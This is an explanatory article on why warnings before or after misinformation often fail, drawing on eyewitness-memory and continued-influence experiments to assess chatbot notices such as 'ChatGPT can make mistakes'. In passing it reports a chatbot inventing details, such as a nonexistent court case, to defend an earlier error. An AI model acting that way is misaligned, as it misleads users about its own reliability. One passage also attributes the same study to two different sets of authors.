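# Why forewarnings often fail against misinformation, and what that means for AI error notices

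## What forewarnings and AI error notices are, and how their success is measured

A forewarning is a warning that people receive before they encounter information that may mislead them. Psychologists have tested forewarnings for more than forty years, mostly in laboratory studies of memory and reasoning, and AI companies now show users similar notices. OpenAI's ChatGPT carries the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Google puts "AI responses may include mistakes" under its AI-written search answers, as The Decoder reported in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

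In 1982 the psychologists Greene, Flynn and Loftus tested a very similar warning. People watched an event and then read a police cadet's report of it, which contained errors. The researchers told some of them that the cadet was inexperienced, so "some of the information in the paragraph may have been inaccurate" (quoted in Blank and Launay, 2014, *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*). The warning helped when it came before the report, but not when it came after.

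The cadet warning and the ChatGPT notice are similarly worded but used in quite different circumstances. Greene and colleagues warned people about a single paragraph by a single author, gave a reason for doubting that author, and addressed readers who had seen the event for themselves. OpenAI's notice covers every answer on every subject, gives no reason, and stays in place from one conversation to the next. Most people who ask ChatGPT a question have no answer of their own to compare with the one they get, but unlike the people in the laboratory, they can look the matter up.

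### Kinds of warning

Psychologists classify warnings partly by when they come. A post-warning follows the misleading information, in most experiments just before the memory test. Blank and Launay point out that the timing also affects what researchers can learn from a warning's effects. People who get a forewarning may read the misleading account more critically, search their memory more carefully later, or both. People who get a post-warning just before the test have already read the account, so any benefit has to come from how they remember or what they choose to report.

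Warnings also differ in how much they give away. With a general warning, people learn that errors are possible or present but not which items are wrong. A specific warning picks out a particular item, or a kind of item, as wrong or doubtful. Blank and Launay, who pooled 25 papers on post-warnings, use a finer scale with four levels:

- *Possibility*: the account may contain errors. The cadet warning belongs here.
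- *Presence*: the account does contain errors, but the experimenter does not say how many or where.
- *Logic of opposition*: nothing in the account is a correct answer to any question on the test, so anyone who remembers reading a detail there should not give it as an answer.
- *Identification*: the experimenter names the false detail. In one experiment from 1993, participants learned that the woman in the slides had not eaten cereal for breakfast, contrary to what they had just read.

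Warnings at any point on this scale can have two further features. In an enlightenment warning, the experimenter also explains why and how the false information came to be there. Other researchers discredit the source by questioning its competence, as with the cadet, or its neutrality, as when participants learn that an account of a car accident came from the driver who was defending herself in court.

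An "error notice" here means a standing statement in an AI product that its output may be wrong. The ChatGPT notice is at the lowest level of Blank and Launay's scale, possibility. Its timing is harder to classify. It is a forewarning if the user sees it before asking a question, but it stays on the screen after the answer arrives, when it could act as a post-warning. If the user has stopped noticing it, it may act as neither.

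OpenAI has changed the wording over time. In May 2023 users read that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", which the programmer Willison, in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, called clearly inadequate. He argued that the phrase suggested an occasional slip, when the chatbot would also invent new details, such as a nonexistent court case, to defend an earlier mistake. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* goes further. It lists fabricated quotations and citations among the likely errors, cautions that the model can sound confident when it is wrong, and advises readers always to verify quotes, data and technical information. The page thus provides a specific warning and some enlightenment, both of which the short notice lacks.

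Some social media platforms use provenance labels, which identify content as made by AI. People easily confuse these with the error notices that chatbot makers use. Readers may take a provenance label as a hint about accuracy, but it gives no information about whether the content is accurate, and an AI-generated article can have no errors.

### The two standard experiments

Most of what psychologists know about warnings comes from two experimental designs. One measures the misinformation effect, in which people remember an event less accurately, or remember false details, after encountering a misleading account of it. Participants see an event, receive a misleading account of it, and then take a memory test. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun stopped at a junction and then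 knocked down a pedestrian. Some students saw a stop sign at the junction and others saw a yield sign. They then immediately answered 20 questions, one of which mentioned the sign in passing and named the wrong one for about half the students. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, they saw pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before. The correct slide was chosen by 75% of students whose question had mentioned the right sign but only 41% of those whose question had mentioned the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. To test a warning, researchers insert it before the misleading account or between the account and the test.

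The other design measures the continued influence effect, in which people keep reasoning from a claim after learning that it is false. Participants read a claim and then a correction, and answer questions that call for inference. The classic version is Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiment about a warehouse fire. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated it closely with 44 French speakers in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*. Participants read 15 short messages. In the sixth, one group read that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet before the fire. In the thirteenth, a police investigator corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. A comparison group learned from the start that it was empty. Everyone then answered questions, such as where the explosions had probably taken place, by dividing ten points among four possible answers. The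 more points people gave to the storage closet, the more they were still relying on the withdrawn claim. The group that had read the false claim relied on it more than the comparison group did, as in the original experiment.

Neither design matches a chatbot user's situation. The witness in the first remembers the event, and a warning may prompt them to consult that memory. The reader in the second receives an explicit correction. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an unfamiliar medicine usually has no relevant memory and receives no correction, and any false statement in the answer looks just like the true ones around it.

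### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Whether a warning "works" depends on what the researcher measures. One possible measure is trust in the source. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) measured this trust by having people rate eight statements, such as "I trust AI-generated content", on a scale from 0 to 10.

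Spearing and colleagues measured people's trust in AI-generated information separately from their reliance on a particular claim. Participants read a one-sided article, generated with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics (the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone), and then rated their agreement with seven statements about such policies. A passage explaining why AI-generated text can be biased or false lowered people's trust in AI-generated information, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their conclusions. Spearing and colleagues note that even someone who distrusts AI in general may rely on an AI-written claim that fits what they already believe. Users' reports of being more wary after seeing an error notice are therefore weak evidence of how much they will rely on the next answer.

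Checking is a further outcome, and Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate trying to verify an answer from finding the error, since someone can open a cited source and misread it. People can also become sceptical without checking anything, or reject an answer without having found a fault in it. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies of people using AI systems for tasks. Nearly all the studies recorded reliance, but researchers often assumed the earlier steps, scepticism and checking, from a change in the final decision. Blanchard and colleagues would prefer records of behaviour, such as which sources people opened and which answers they revised. This gap matters especially for the ChatGPT notice, because its second sentence is an instruction to check.

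Reliance, meaning that a person acts on an AI system's answer, is easy to count but hard to interpret. It is appropriate when people use right answers and reject wrong ones, so a fall in reliance could be good or bad. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, counted how often medical students changed a diagnosis after ChatGPT had supposedly disagreed with them, and found that the notice made no difference. They had written each case to fit both diagnoses, so changing was neither right nor wrong. The count therefore shows how often students took advice, but not whether they could tell good advice from bad.

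That last ability is called discernment. It is arguably the most important outcome for an error notice, because most of a good AI system's output is correct and users lose something when they discard it.

### Discernment and response bias

Psychologists separate discernment from general doubt with signal detection theory, a mathematical framework that began in the study of the senses. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) apply it to judgments of truth in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* Accepting a true statement is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. People may have many false alarms because they cannot tell true from false or because they accept nearly everything, and these two problems need different remedies. Hubeny and colleagues add that people tend to accept statements readily, which reflects that most of the information they meet is true.

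The usual measure of discernment is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true items that people accept, F is the share of false items that they accept, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. When people accept true and false items equally often, d′ is zero. Something close to this happened in a pilot study that Loftus and colleagues describe. People who had read a misleading question said "yes" to the sign they had really seen 71% of the time and to the other sign 70% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.03. (Many of them seem to have said "yes" to whichever sign came up first, so for the main experiments the researchers switched to pairs of slides.)

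The companion measure is response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject items regardless of whether they are true. A common index is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. Here, negative values mean a leaning towards "true" and positive values a leaning towards "false" (*Misinformation effects in an online sample*, 2021). Discernment can change without a change in bias. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022), people who had to judge news headlines quickly got worse at telling real ones from false ones but did not become more or less inclined to call headlines true.

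The distinction matters for warnings. Suppose readers accept 80% of a chatbot's true answers and 60% of its false ones. One warning only makes them stricter about all answers, while another helps them pick out the errors.

| | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions if 90% of answers are true | Correct decisions if 50% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 | 76% | 60% |
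| Warning that only makes readers stricter | 63% | 40% | 0.59 | −0.04 | 63% | 62% |
| Warning that helps readers spot errors | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 78% | 70% |

Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are true. Without a warning, readers accept 720 of the true answers and 60 of the 100 false ones. They decide correctly in 760 cases, counting the 40 false answers they reject. After the warning that only makes them stricter, they accept about 568 true answers and 40 false ones. They accept 20 fewer errors but reject 152 more right answers, so the share of correct decisions drops from 76% to about 63%. This warning is worthwhile only if accepting an error does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer (152 divided by 20). With the warning that helps them spot errors, readers also accept 20 fewer errors, but they still accept all 720 true answers.

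The 90% in this example is close to the measured accuracy of a real system. For The New York Times, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches from a standard test of factual questions and found that Google's AI answers were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, The Decoder reports. For the invented readers, the break-even ratio would be about 4.8 at 85% accuracy, 8.5 at 91% and 84 at 99%. So the more accurate the system, the more harm a warning does if it only makes people stricter.

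Strictness can still be sensible. A wrong dose of a medicine can easily do thousands of times more harm than spending a few minutes confirming a right one, and a user who doubts a correct answer may well still end up using it if they check it instead of discarding it. "Check important info" is therefore sensible advice, because it directs effort to answers where errors would do a lot of harm. But users have to work out which answers those are, and important answers are not necessarily the ones most likely to be wrong.

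In surveys of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found that common measures such as fact-checks and media-literacy tips reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information. It is uncertain how much of this happens outside experiments. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that general scepticism may partly result from how researchers design their studies, for instance when they include many false items.

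The mix of items can also distort the results in the other direction. When half of the answers are false, the warning that only makes readers stricter looks mildly helpful, because correct decisions rise from 60% to 62%. If a researcher shows people only false answers, the two warnings in the table look the same, because both cut acceptance of false answers from 60% to 40%. Spearing and colleagues gave their participants either the misleading article on economics or an unrelated one about a retiring radio host. We can tell from their scores whether a warning reduced the misleading article's influence, but not whether it would have reduced the influence of an accurate article on the same subject just as much.

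## Theories of how a warning protects people

A warning can make people stricter about everything or better at spotting errors, depending on what it changes in their thinking. Psychologists have proposed six ways a warning could help. People might read more critically, work out where a remembered detail came from, stop favouring an answer suggested to them, approach a memory test differently, replace a false element in their picture of events, or prepare arguments against a claim. Blank and Launay suspect that most warnings work in several of these ways at once. The distinctions still matter because each process requires something different of the reader, such as a memory of the event or an alternative explanation.

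### Critical reading

Only a forewarning can change how people read an account. Someone who knows it may contain errors can compare each statement with what they saw, notice a mismatch and reject the false detail straight away. In *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*, Higham, Blank and Luna (2017) consider this the most likely reason forewarnings reduce the misinformation effect so well.

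Noticing a mismatch can even improve memory. Higham and colleagues showed people slides of a murder and, after each slide, had them read a short narrative containing a false detail. People who noticed a discrepancy later remembered the original detail better than details they hadn't been misled about. The researchers think this happens because people who notice a change recall the original and also remember that the accounts differed.

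People can notice that misinformation conflicts with their memory of an event only if they remember the event well enough. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) report in *The history of an idea* that people accept misinformation more readily when it reaches them long after the event, perhaps because their weakened memory no longer conflicts with it. A reader with no memory of the event can still look for contradictions and implausible statements, but many false statements are plausible.

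### Source monitoring

Source monitoring means working out where remembered information came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the framework that most researchers in this field now use. According to this framework, people infer a memory's origin when they remember it, rather than reading it from a stored label. They base the inference on how much the memory contains of colour and sound, place and time, emotion, and the mental work they did at the time, such as imagining a scene while reading about it. Memories of things people saw usually have more visual and spatial detail than memories of things they read.

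People can make this inference quickly or slowly. Usually they judge quickly, and a vivid memory of a screwdriver feels like something they saw. They can also reason more slowly, by trying to recall what else was in the toolbox or by asking whether the screwdriver was in the slides or only in the written account. Mistakes are more likely when the two sources resemble each other, when the memory is vague, when people pictured what they read, and when they judge carelessly. A warning just before the test can affect only the last of these, by giving people a reason to take more care.

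A simpler theory is that the memory of a source fades, so errors increase with time. *The suggestibility effect*, from the University of Bristol, contrasts this with the source-monitoring framework, under which errors depend on how distinctive the sources are. A warning that asks people to think harder about the source could be enough if they still have the evidence and are not using it, but it is useless if the memory of the source has gone.

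Lindsay and Johnson tested this in 1989. Some participants took an ordinary yes/no test, and those who had been misled showed the usual misinformation effect. Others had to say where they remembered each item from, and for them the effect disappeared. They had enough information to identify the text's false details without being told it was wrong, and being asked about the source made them use it. A later thesis, *And that's the way it was*, notes as a limitation that participants read the misleading text immediately after the event, while real witnesses may testify years later.

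Lindsay's 1990 experiment shows that people can try to identify the source of a memory and fail. Just before the test, he warned participants that none of the correct answers had appeared in the story, a kind of warning that Blank and Launay call logic of opposition. Yet when Lindsay had made the slides and the story hard to tell apart, people still reported some of the story's details as things they had seen. They had mistaken what they had read for what they had seen. They were not deferring to Lindsay or guessing what he wanted to hear, since he had told them that these answers were wrong.

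Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, found similar errors with a milder warning. In their first experiment, 72 students saw slides that included a coffee jar, a magazine, a soft drink can and a tool, and then read a narrative that misdescribed two of these objects. Before the test, the researchers warned the students that the narrative was mostly accurate but wrong about some details. They asked the students to write down whatever they remembered from either source, and to write a detail twice if they remembered it from both. Of 117 reports of false details, 11 appeared twice, meaning the student remembered seeing an object that was only in the narrative.

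Echterhoff, Hirst and Hussy looked for direct signs that warned people monitor sources more carefully. They discredited the author of an account, such as the driver defending herself in court, only after people had read it. According to the summary in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026), warned people took longer to answer questions about things mentioned in the account and rated their memories of the real event higher for visual detail, vividness and clarity of place. Johnson and colleagues expect people to use these qualities when they infer a source.

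Smołka and Rubínová made the task harder by showing 309 participants videos of four similar surveillance missions, then a video in which someone else described the first mission with some errors. A general warning reduced errors when people had to recognise the right answer, but not when they had to recall it. People also found it harder to resist a false detail taken from one of the other three missions than a completely new one, because they had seen it in a different video. Someone who has asked a chatbot about the same illness six times and read a few websites might have similar trouble remembering which statement came from where.

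### Tainted truth

More suspicion can also make people reject accurate information. In a 2007 study, Echterhoff and colleagues found that warned people rejected some details they had seen in the original event when the discredited source had also reported them. The researchers named this the tainted truth effect, because an accurate detail became suspect merely by appearing in the source's account. The participants seem to have distrusted anything they recognised from the account, without considering whether it had also been in the event.

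The tainted truth effect seems modest in the post-warning experiments that Blank and Launay pooled. The average loss on control details was under a third of the average gain on misled ones, and it was not statistically significant. That is reassuring for police interviews, but the comparison probably understates the effect. In many of the experiments, the account mentioned control details only in vague terms ("a tool") or left them out, so it contained little accurate information for warned people to reject.

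A warning that makes people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors could do more harm with a chatbot than in an experiment. Researchers plant a few false details in an account and mainly study what happens to those, whereas an error notice covers every answer, and most of the statements a suspicious user doubts will be correct.

### Correcting a bias towards the suggested answer

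In 1985 McCloskey and Zaragoza offered an explanation of the misinformation effect that involves no damage to memory. As Belli and colleagues explain it, many people in these experiments never took in the original detail, or have forgotten it for ordinary reasons. These people guess if they were given no misinformation, but if they were, they remember what the misleading account said and choose that.

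An invented example shows how large an effect this could produce. Suppose 100 people saw a hammer and 40 of them remember it. Asked to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver, the other 60 guess, and 30 of them are right, so accuracy is 70%. Now suppose another 100 people saw the hammer and 40 remember it, but all of them later read that the tool was a screwdriver. Of the 60 who don't remember the hammer, 30 choose the screwdriver because they recall it from the text, and the other 30 guess, 15 of them correctly. Accuracy drops to 55%, although both groups remember the hammer equally well.

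McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore modified the test so that people choose between the hammer and something new, such as a wrench. Because the screwdriver is not an option, both groups in the example would score 70%, and any gap would be evidence of real damage to memory. Results from this test have been mixed. Belli and colleagues report that a gap appeared in several studies that tested people after days, but rarely in studies that tested them within half an hour.

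A warning could correct this bias very effectively. If the 30 people who recall the screwdriver decide to ignore the text, they have to guess, and accuracy returns to 70%. If they instead reject the screwdriver because they read it in the text, they are left with the hammer, and accuracy rises to 85%, which is higher than if nobody had misled them. They remember no more than before, but they can find the right answer by elimination because the test offers only two. Blank and Launay make the same point about choice tests, and add that when people have to recall an answer unaided, correcting the bias may not help much by itself. A chatbot user who rejects an answer usually has to recall one unaided, because the screen shows no list of alternatives.

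If misinformation damages memory, a later warning can help only if the damage is temporary. According to the oldest explanation of the misinformation effect, the new detail overwrites the old one, so no later warning could bring the old one back. Higham and colleagues note that most researchers have abandoned this view, largely because people can sometimes recover the original detail, although Chan and LaPaglia revived a version of it in 2013. Belli and colleagues did find signs of impairment. Their warned students recalled 37% of the objects that the narrative had misdescribed and 47% of the others. The researchers tested 36 people who had never seen the objects and confirmed that part of this gap came from guessing, but after later experiments they concluded that guessing could not be the whole explanation.

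### Understanding the task

Blank, and later Oeberst and Blank, argued that the misinformation effect depends heavily on what people think a memory test requires. Participants normally have no reason to suspect that the event and the account disagree, so they use a strategy that Higham and colleagues call "search-and-accept". They search their memory for one relevant detail and report the first one that seems familiar. This is sensible if the two sources agree, but when the account is false, the false detail is often the first to come to mind.

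A warning can shift people to a "search-and-discriminate" strategy. Expecting that they may remember two conflicting details, they look for both, ask where each came from, and choose between them. Source monitoring and bias correction are then parts of this strategy, which people adopt once they understand the situation. Enlightenment warnings should be especially good at prompting it, because they show people exactly what kind of task they face. Blank and Launay also suggest that an explanation gives people a reason to cooperate, whereas those who learn only that errors are present may become generally sceptical or resentful.

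This theory also explains why a general warning can fail even with someone who takes it seriously. Higham and colleagues describe a person who has heard that the account contains errors, searches for two details and finds only one. If the person believes that errors are rare, they take the lack of a second detail as evidence that this question is safe and report the one they found, which may well be false. A warning about particular questions prevents this, because the person knows that a second detail exists and keeps searching. To test this, Higham and colleagues marked questions in red or green according to whether people had read something false about them. The colours eliminated the misinformation effect, but a general warning alone did not.

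The same reasoning applies even more strongly to chatbots. A user who knows that a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, and can think of nothing that contradicts its current answer, has fairly good grounds for accepting it. This user believes the error notice but still has no reason to doubt this answer more than any other.

### Replacing a false element in a mental model

The continued influence effect needs another kind of explanation, because people in those experiments often know that the claim has been withdrawn. According to the model-updating account, readers of a news story build a mental model that connects causes and consequences. A false claim often supplies the cause of an event, such as a fire or a pollution incident. If a correction removes that cause without replacing it, the event has no explanation, and many people continue to reason from a complete but wrong model instead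 of an incomplete one. A correction that provides a new cause works better because readers can replace the old one with it, though the false claim often still has some influence.

According to a competing explanation, the retrieval-failure account, the problem occurs when people make a judgment. The claim and the correction are both in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. If this is right, a warning should help as long as people can recall it when they answer, whereas the model-updating account implies that they need the warning before they build the claim into their model.

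In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the two accounts against each other with 435 people. Participants read about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. One reporter said a pharmaceutical company had dumped toxic waste, and another later said there was no evidence of this. Each reporter was either a credible journalist or a blogger with a record of getting things wrong. Half of the participants learned how credible each reporter was just before reading that reporter's statement. The other half learned it only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about how they understood the situation. All participants then did unrelated tasks for 45 minutes before the final questions.

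When people knew about the reporters in advance, they relied less on the dumping claim if it came from the blogger. His credibility accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in their final judgments, compared with less than 1% when they found out afterwards. The answers to the nine questions suggest that this is because early information about the first reporter affected how far people built the claim into their understanding of the story, which in turn explained all of the information's effect on their final judgments. For the second reporter, it explained only part of the effect.

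These results favour the model-updating account, but the retrieval-failure account could also explain them if participants in the late group had forgotten which man was the blogger by the time they answered the final questions. We do not know how many had forgotten, because Hey and colleagues displayed the descriptions again when they asked people to rate the reporters. The practical advice would be similar in either case, since a warning that comes after the claim and is then forgotten does little good.

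People in the late group trusted the first reporter by default. Before they learned anything about him, they agreed with him about as much as people who knew he was a credible journalist did.

### Preparing counterarguments

When a message tries to persuade with arguments and doesn't just give details, a forewarning can also motivate people to think of objections before they hear it. Inoculation theory includes this idea and adds that people need material to argue with, usually a weakened version of the coming argument and its refutation. A warning alone supplies only the motive. Someone who knows the subject can come up with objections unaided, but someone who asks a question because they know little about it probably cannot.

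### The sleeper effect

Even a warning that works at first may stop working before people use the information. In a study of American soldiers during the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield found that an army propaganda film influenced opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They called this delayed increase the sleeper effect. Psychologists now use the term for messages that people at first discount, for example because the source is untrustworthy, and later find more persuasive.

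Hovland's first explanation was that people forget the source but remember the message. His later experiments contradicted this, because many participants could still name the untrustworthy source when he asked. He and Weiss then proposed that people keep both memories but lose the connection between them. Someone might remember both an argument about atomic submarines and reading an unreliable newspaper, but not think of the newspaper when they think about submarines.

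The effect proved hard to reproduce, and by the mid-1970s some reviewers thought it did not exist. In 1988 Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues reported 17 experiments and identified conditions under which it appeared reliably. People had to note the important arguments in the message, learn the reason for doubt after the message, and rate the source's trustworthiness immediately afterwards. When the reason for doubt came first, the effect mostly did not appear. The researchers proposed that the message and the warning act like two opposing messages, and that the influence of whichever comes second fades faster.

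*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the available studies. People who had received a reason to doubt the message became slightly more persuaded over time, by 0.08 standard deviations on average, while people who had received a reason to trust it became less persuaded, by about 0.21. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by 0.29 standard deviations, and nearly three quarters of this came from the trusted messages losing influence. On average, then, a source's trustworthiness matters less over time, but discredited claims regain little influence.

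An article's influence does sometimes grow in the time after people read a disclaimer. In a 1978 experiment by Gruder and colleagues, which Kumkale and Albarracín include, people read an article about the length of the working week together with a disclaimer. The disclaimer at first cancelled the article's influence (−0.01 standard deviations compared with people who had not read it), but the influence later grew by 0.44 standard deviations. With another article, about left turns at red lights, the disclaimer left more of the influence in place (0.33 standard deviations), and the influence did not grow later. This fits the theory, because influence can grow later only if the disclaimer was suppressing some of it at first. A test immediately after a warning may therefore give the best results for the warnings whose benefits will later disappear.

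Kumkale and Albarracín also found larger sleeper effects among people who were more able or more motivated to think about the message. Careful readers remember the arguments better, so the arguments can influence them more once they no longer connect them with the source. Reminding people of the source might help. In a 1953 study by Kelman and Hovland, persuasion fell by 0.21 standard deviations when the researchers reminded people of the untrustworthy source just before the later measurement, and rose by 0.11 when they did not, though neither change was statistically significant.

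Labels seem to lose their influence in a similar way. In *Source memory for advertisements* (2020), people found statements about products less credible when they were labelled "advertisement", but the label made much less difference when people rated the statements again later. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) raises the same concern about "disputed" tags on news stories, since a reader may later receive the same story from a friend without the tag. A chatbot answer can lose its notice even faster, as when a student copies a paragraph from ChatGPT into an essay without the notice. A week later, the paragraph looks like the rest of the essay.

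### Eyewitnesses and chatbot users

Most of these theories describe someone who has two pieces of information and relies on the wrong one. For example, a warning can prompt a witness who saw a hammer, but later read a false description of it, to rely on the original memory. A person who asks ChatGPT for the dose of an unfamiliar medicine has no earlier memory of the correct dose to use instead of the answer.

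When users don't already know the answer to their question, a warning protects them less in nearly every one of these ways. They can read the AI's answer critically, but they remember nothing that would contradict it. They may search for a second, conflicting detail and not find one. If they correct for a bias towards the suggested answer, they are left with no answer. Without knowledge of the subject, they will find it hard to think of objections. They can remove a false claim from their understanding of the situation, but they don't know what should replace it.

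Source monitoring is also less useful for judging AI answers than it was in the eyewitness experiments. There, the question was what the slides showed, so knowing where a detail came from nearly settled whether it was right. In Lindsay's experiment it settled this completely, since every answer from the story was wrong. But a user can correctly remember that ChatGPT supplied a dose and still not know whether the dose is right. If nine in ten of ChatGPT's answers are correct, the fact that it made a claim is mild evidence for the claim.

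Some chatbot users already have another answer or can easily get one. A programmer can run the code that a chatbot has written, an accountant may notice that a total is implausible, and someone who asks for a summary of a report can open the report. Others can look for an independent source. "Check important info" may be more useful than the warning about mistakes that precedes it, because checking supplies the second piece of information that most of the theories assume people have.

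### Six candidate conditions

These theories imply six conditions that should make a warning more likely to succeed, though a warning need not meet all of them. The cadet warning in the 1982 study was vague but still helped as a forewarning, presumably because the readers had just seen the event and could compare what they read with it.

1. **The warning comes close to the claim or to its use.** The theories of critical reading and of mental models favour a warning just before the claim, while people can still decide whether to accept it. Source monitoring and the task-understanding theory also allow for one just before people use the information, when they are searching their memories. The worst time, judging by research on the sleeper effect, is after the claim but long before its use.

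2. **It narrows down what to doubt.** This follows most directly from the task-understanding theory, since people who expect few errors and do not know where they are will stop searching too early. The tainted truth effect is another reason: a warning about everything also casts doubt on what is accurate.

3. **It explains why errors occur.** On the task-understanding theory, an explanation helps people to choose a better strategy. On the mental-model theory, it gives them a way to make sense of a false claim, which they can then give up more easily. For a chatbot, a useful explanation would also help users to predict errors, for example by telling them that the system can produce a convincing reference to an article that does not exist.

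4. **The reader has another answer or can get one.** The mental-model theory requires this explicitly, and critical reading, the correction of bias and the task-understanding theory all assume it. Inoculation theory has a similar requirement, though there the reader needs counterarguments. If only one of the six conditions were essential, it would probably be this one.

5. **The link between the claim and its source survives until use.** Source monitoring and the sleeper effect both point to this condition. A person who no longer connects a claim with the chatbot cannot apply a warning about the chatbot to it. The condition matters little if the user acts on the answer at once, and a great deal if they store it, forward it or remember it for next year.

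6. **People still notice it after many exposures.** None of the theories predicts this separately, but all of them presuppose it, because a warning that nobody takes in cannot change how anyone reads, remembers or reasons. Researchers could mostly ignore the problem in the classic experiments, where participants received a warning once, from an experimenter who had their attention. A regular ChatGPT user may have had the same sentence on the screen thousands of times.

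## Experiments on eyewitness memory: the timing and wording of warnings

Psychologists have tested the timing and wording conditions mainly on eyewitnesses, starting with the police cadet experiment of 1982. In that experiment, Greene, Flynn and Loftus showed a burglary in a series of pictures. The warning about the cadet's inexperience helped only when it came before his paragraph, and even then it reduced the misinformation effect without eliminating it.

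Greene and colleagues also recorded reading times, and people who had been forewarned spent longer on the paragraph, according to *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* (2024). Karanian, Thomas and Race, who wrote that paper, take this as a sign that forewarnings change how people process a misleading account as well as how they later remember the event. But longer reading does not always protect people. *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors* (Wulff, Karanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a finding by Gordon and Thomas that people who had just taken a memory test also spent longer on the details of an account. Gordon and Thomas proposed that these readers learned the details better, including the false ones. The forewarned readers in 1982 presumably used the extra time to compare the paragraph with the pictures they remembered.

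The belief that warnings help only if they come before the misinformation lasted for decades. In August 2013, Blank and Launay found that Wikipedia's article on the misinformation effect still included the claim that later warnings do not help people tell the misinformation apart from the original event. Their own results contradicted this.

### Warnings just before the memory test

The 25 papers in Blank and Launay's review spanned 30 years. Blank and Launay included only experiments in which the warning came immediately before the memory test, because the police can rarely warn a witness before a newspaper or another witness misleads them. AI companies, by contrast, can show a warning before the first answer. The review looked separately at whether people failed to remember what they saw and whether they reported the false detail instead.

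They used odds ratios to compare experiments. Suppose 80% of people answer correctly about a detail when the account has not misled them. Their odds of a correct answer are 80 to 20, or 4. If only 60% of misled people answer correctly, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 1.5, or about 2.67. A ratio of 1 would mean the misinformation had no effect.

In experiments that directly compared warned and unwarned people, the odds ratio for memory of the original details was 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one. For reports of the false details, it was 4.84 without a warning and 2.10 with one. Both ratios fell to 43% of their unwarned values, which is why Blank and Launay say that post-warnings cut the misinformation effect to less than half. This measure is slightly awkward because an odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect. On the logarithmic scale that researchers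 use to average odds ratios, about 31% of the effect on original memory and about 47% of the effect on false reports remained.

The average percentages are easier to interpret:

| | No warning | Post-warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about details that the account misdescribed | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Correct answers about control details | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| False answers from people who had read the false detail | 42.3% | 28.5% |
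| The same false answers from people who had not read it | 17.7% | 19.5% |

The gap in correct answers shrank from 23.2 percentage points to 8.1, and the gap in false answers from 24.6 to about 9. By this measure, just over a third of the misinformation effect remained. Nearly all of the improvement came from better answers about the misdescribed details.

So post-warnings can help, and the 1982 result was not typical. But the benefit varied greatly between experiments, from none to complete protection. Blank and Launay averaged the results with a fixed-effect model, which treats every experiment as an estimate of one true effect. When results vary this much, such an average summarizes past experiments well but is a poor prediction of what a new warning will do.

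Whether a warning improves overall accuracy also depends on how much of the account is false. Suppose a test covers 100 details and the account misdescribes 10 of them. Based on the averages above, a warning would add about 1.2 correct answers on those 10 details and remove about 3 on the other 90. The gains and losses would cancel out if the account misdescribed about 22 details. This calculation is rough because the 3.3-point loss on control details was not statistically significant and the true loss could be zero. But it suggests that researchers need to measure small losses on accurate information precisely before applying these results to an AI system that is right nine times out of ten.

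### General and specific wording

Blank and Launay expected warnings to work better the more specific they were, on the four-level scale from possibility to identification. But specificity did not significantly affect people's memory of the original details (p = 0.28). False reports did differ significantly between the levels (p = 0.011), but not when Blank and Launay left out a single study by Principe and colleagues (p = 0.15). In that study, children overheard adults talking or heard a rumour from other children, and answered questions a week later. They repeated much of the misinformation even after a warning.

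These results give little support to the common view that general warnings are weak, but they do not show that general warnings work as well as specific ones. Seven papers tested warnings about possible errors, and only two tested warnings that identified the false detail. One of those two, by Eakin and colleagues, supplied most of the data on how the most specific warnings affected original memory, and it had found an unusually persistent misinformation effect. With the outlying results removed, general warnings did somewhat worse than the others, as one would expect. With so few studies, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

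The finding still matters in practice because a general warning is often the only honest one available. An experimenter can name the false detail they planted, but a police officer usually does not know what a witness has heard, and an AI company does not know in advance which of its chatbot's answers will be wrong.

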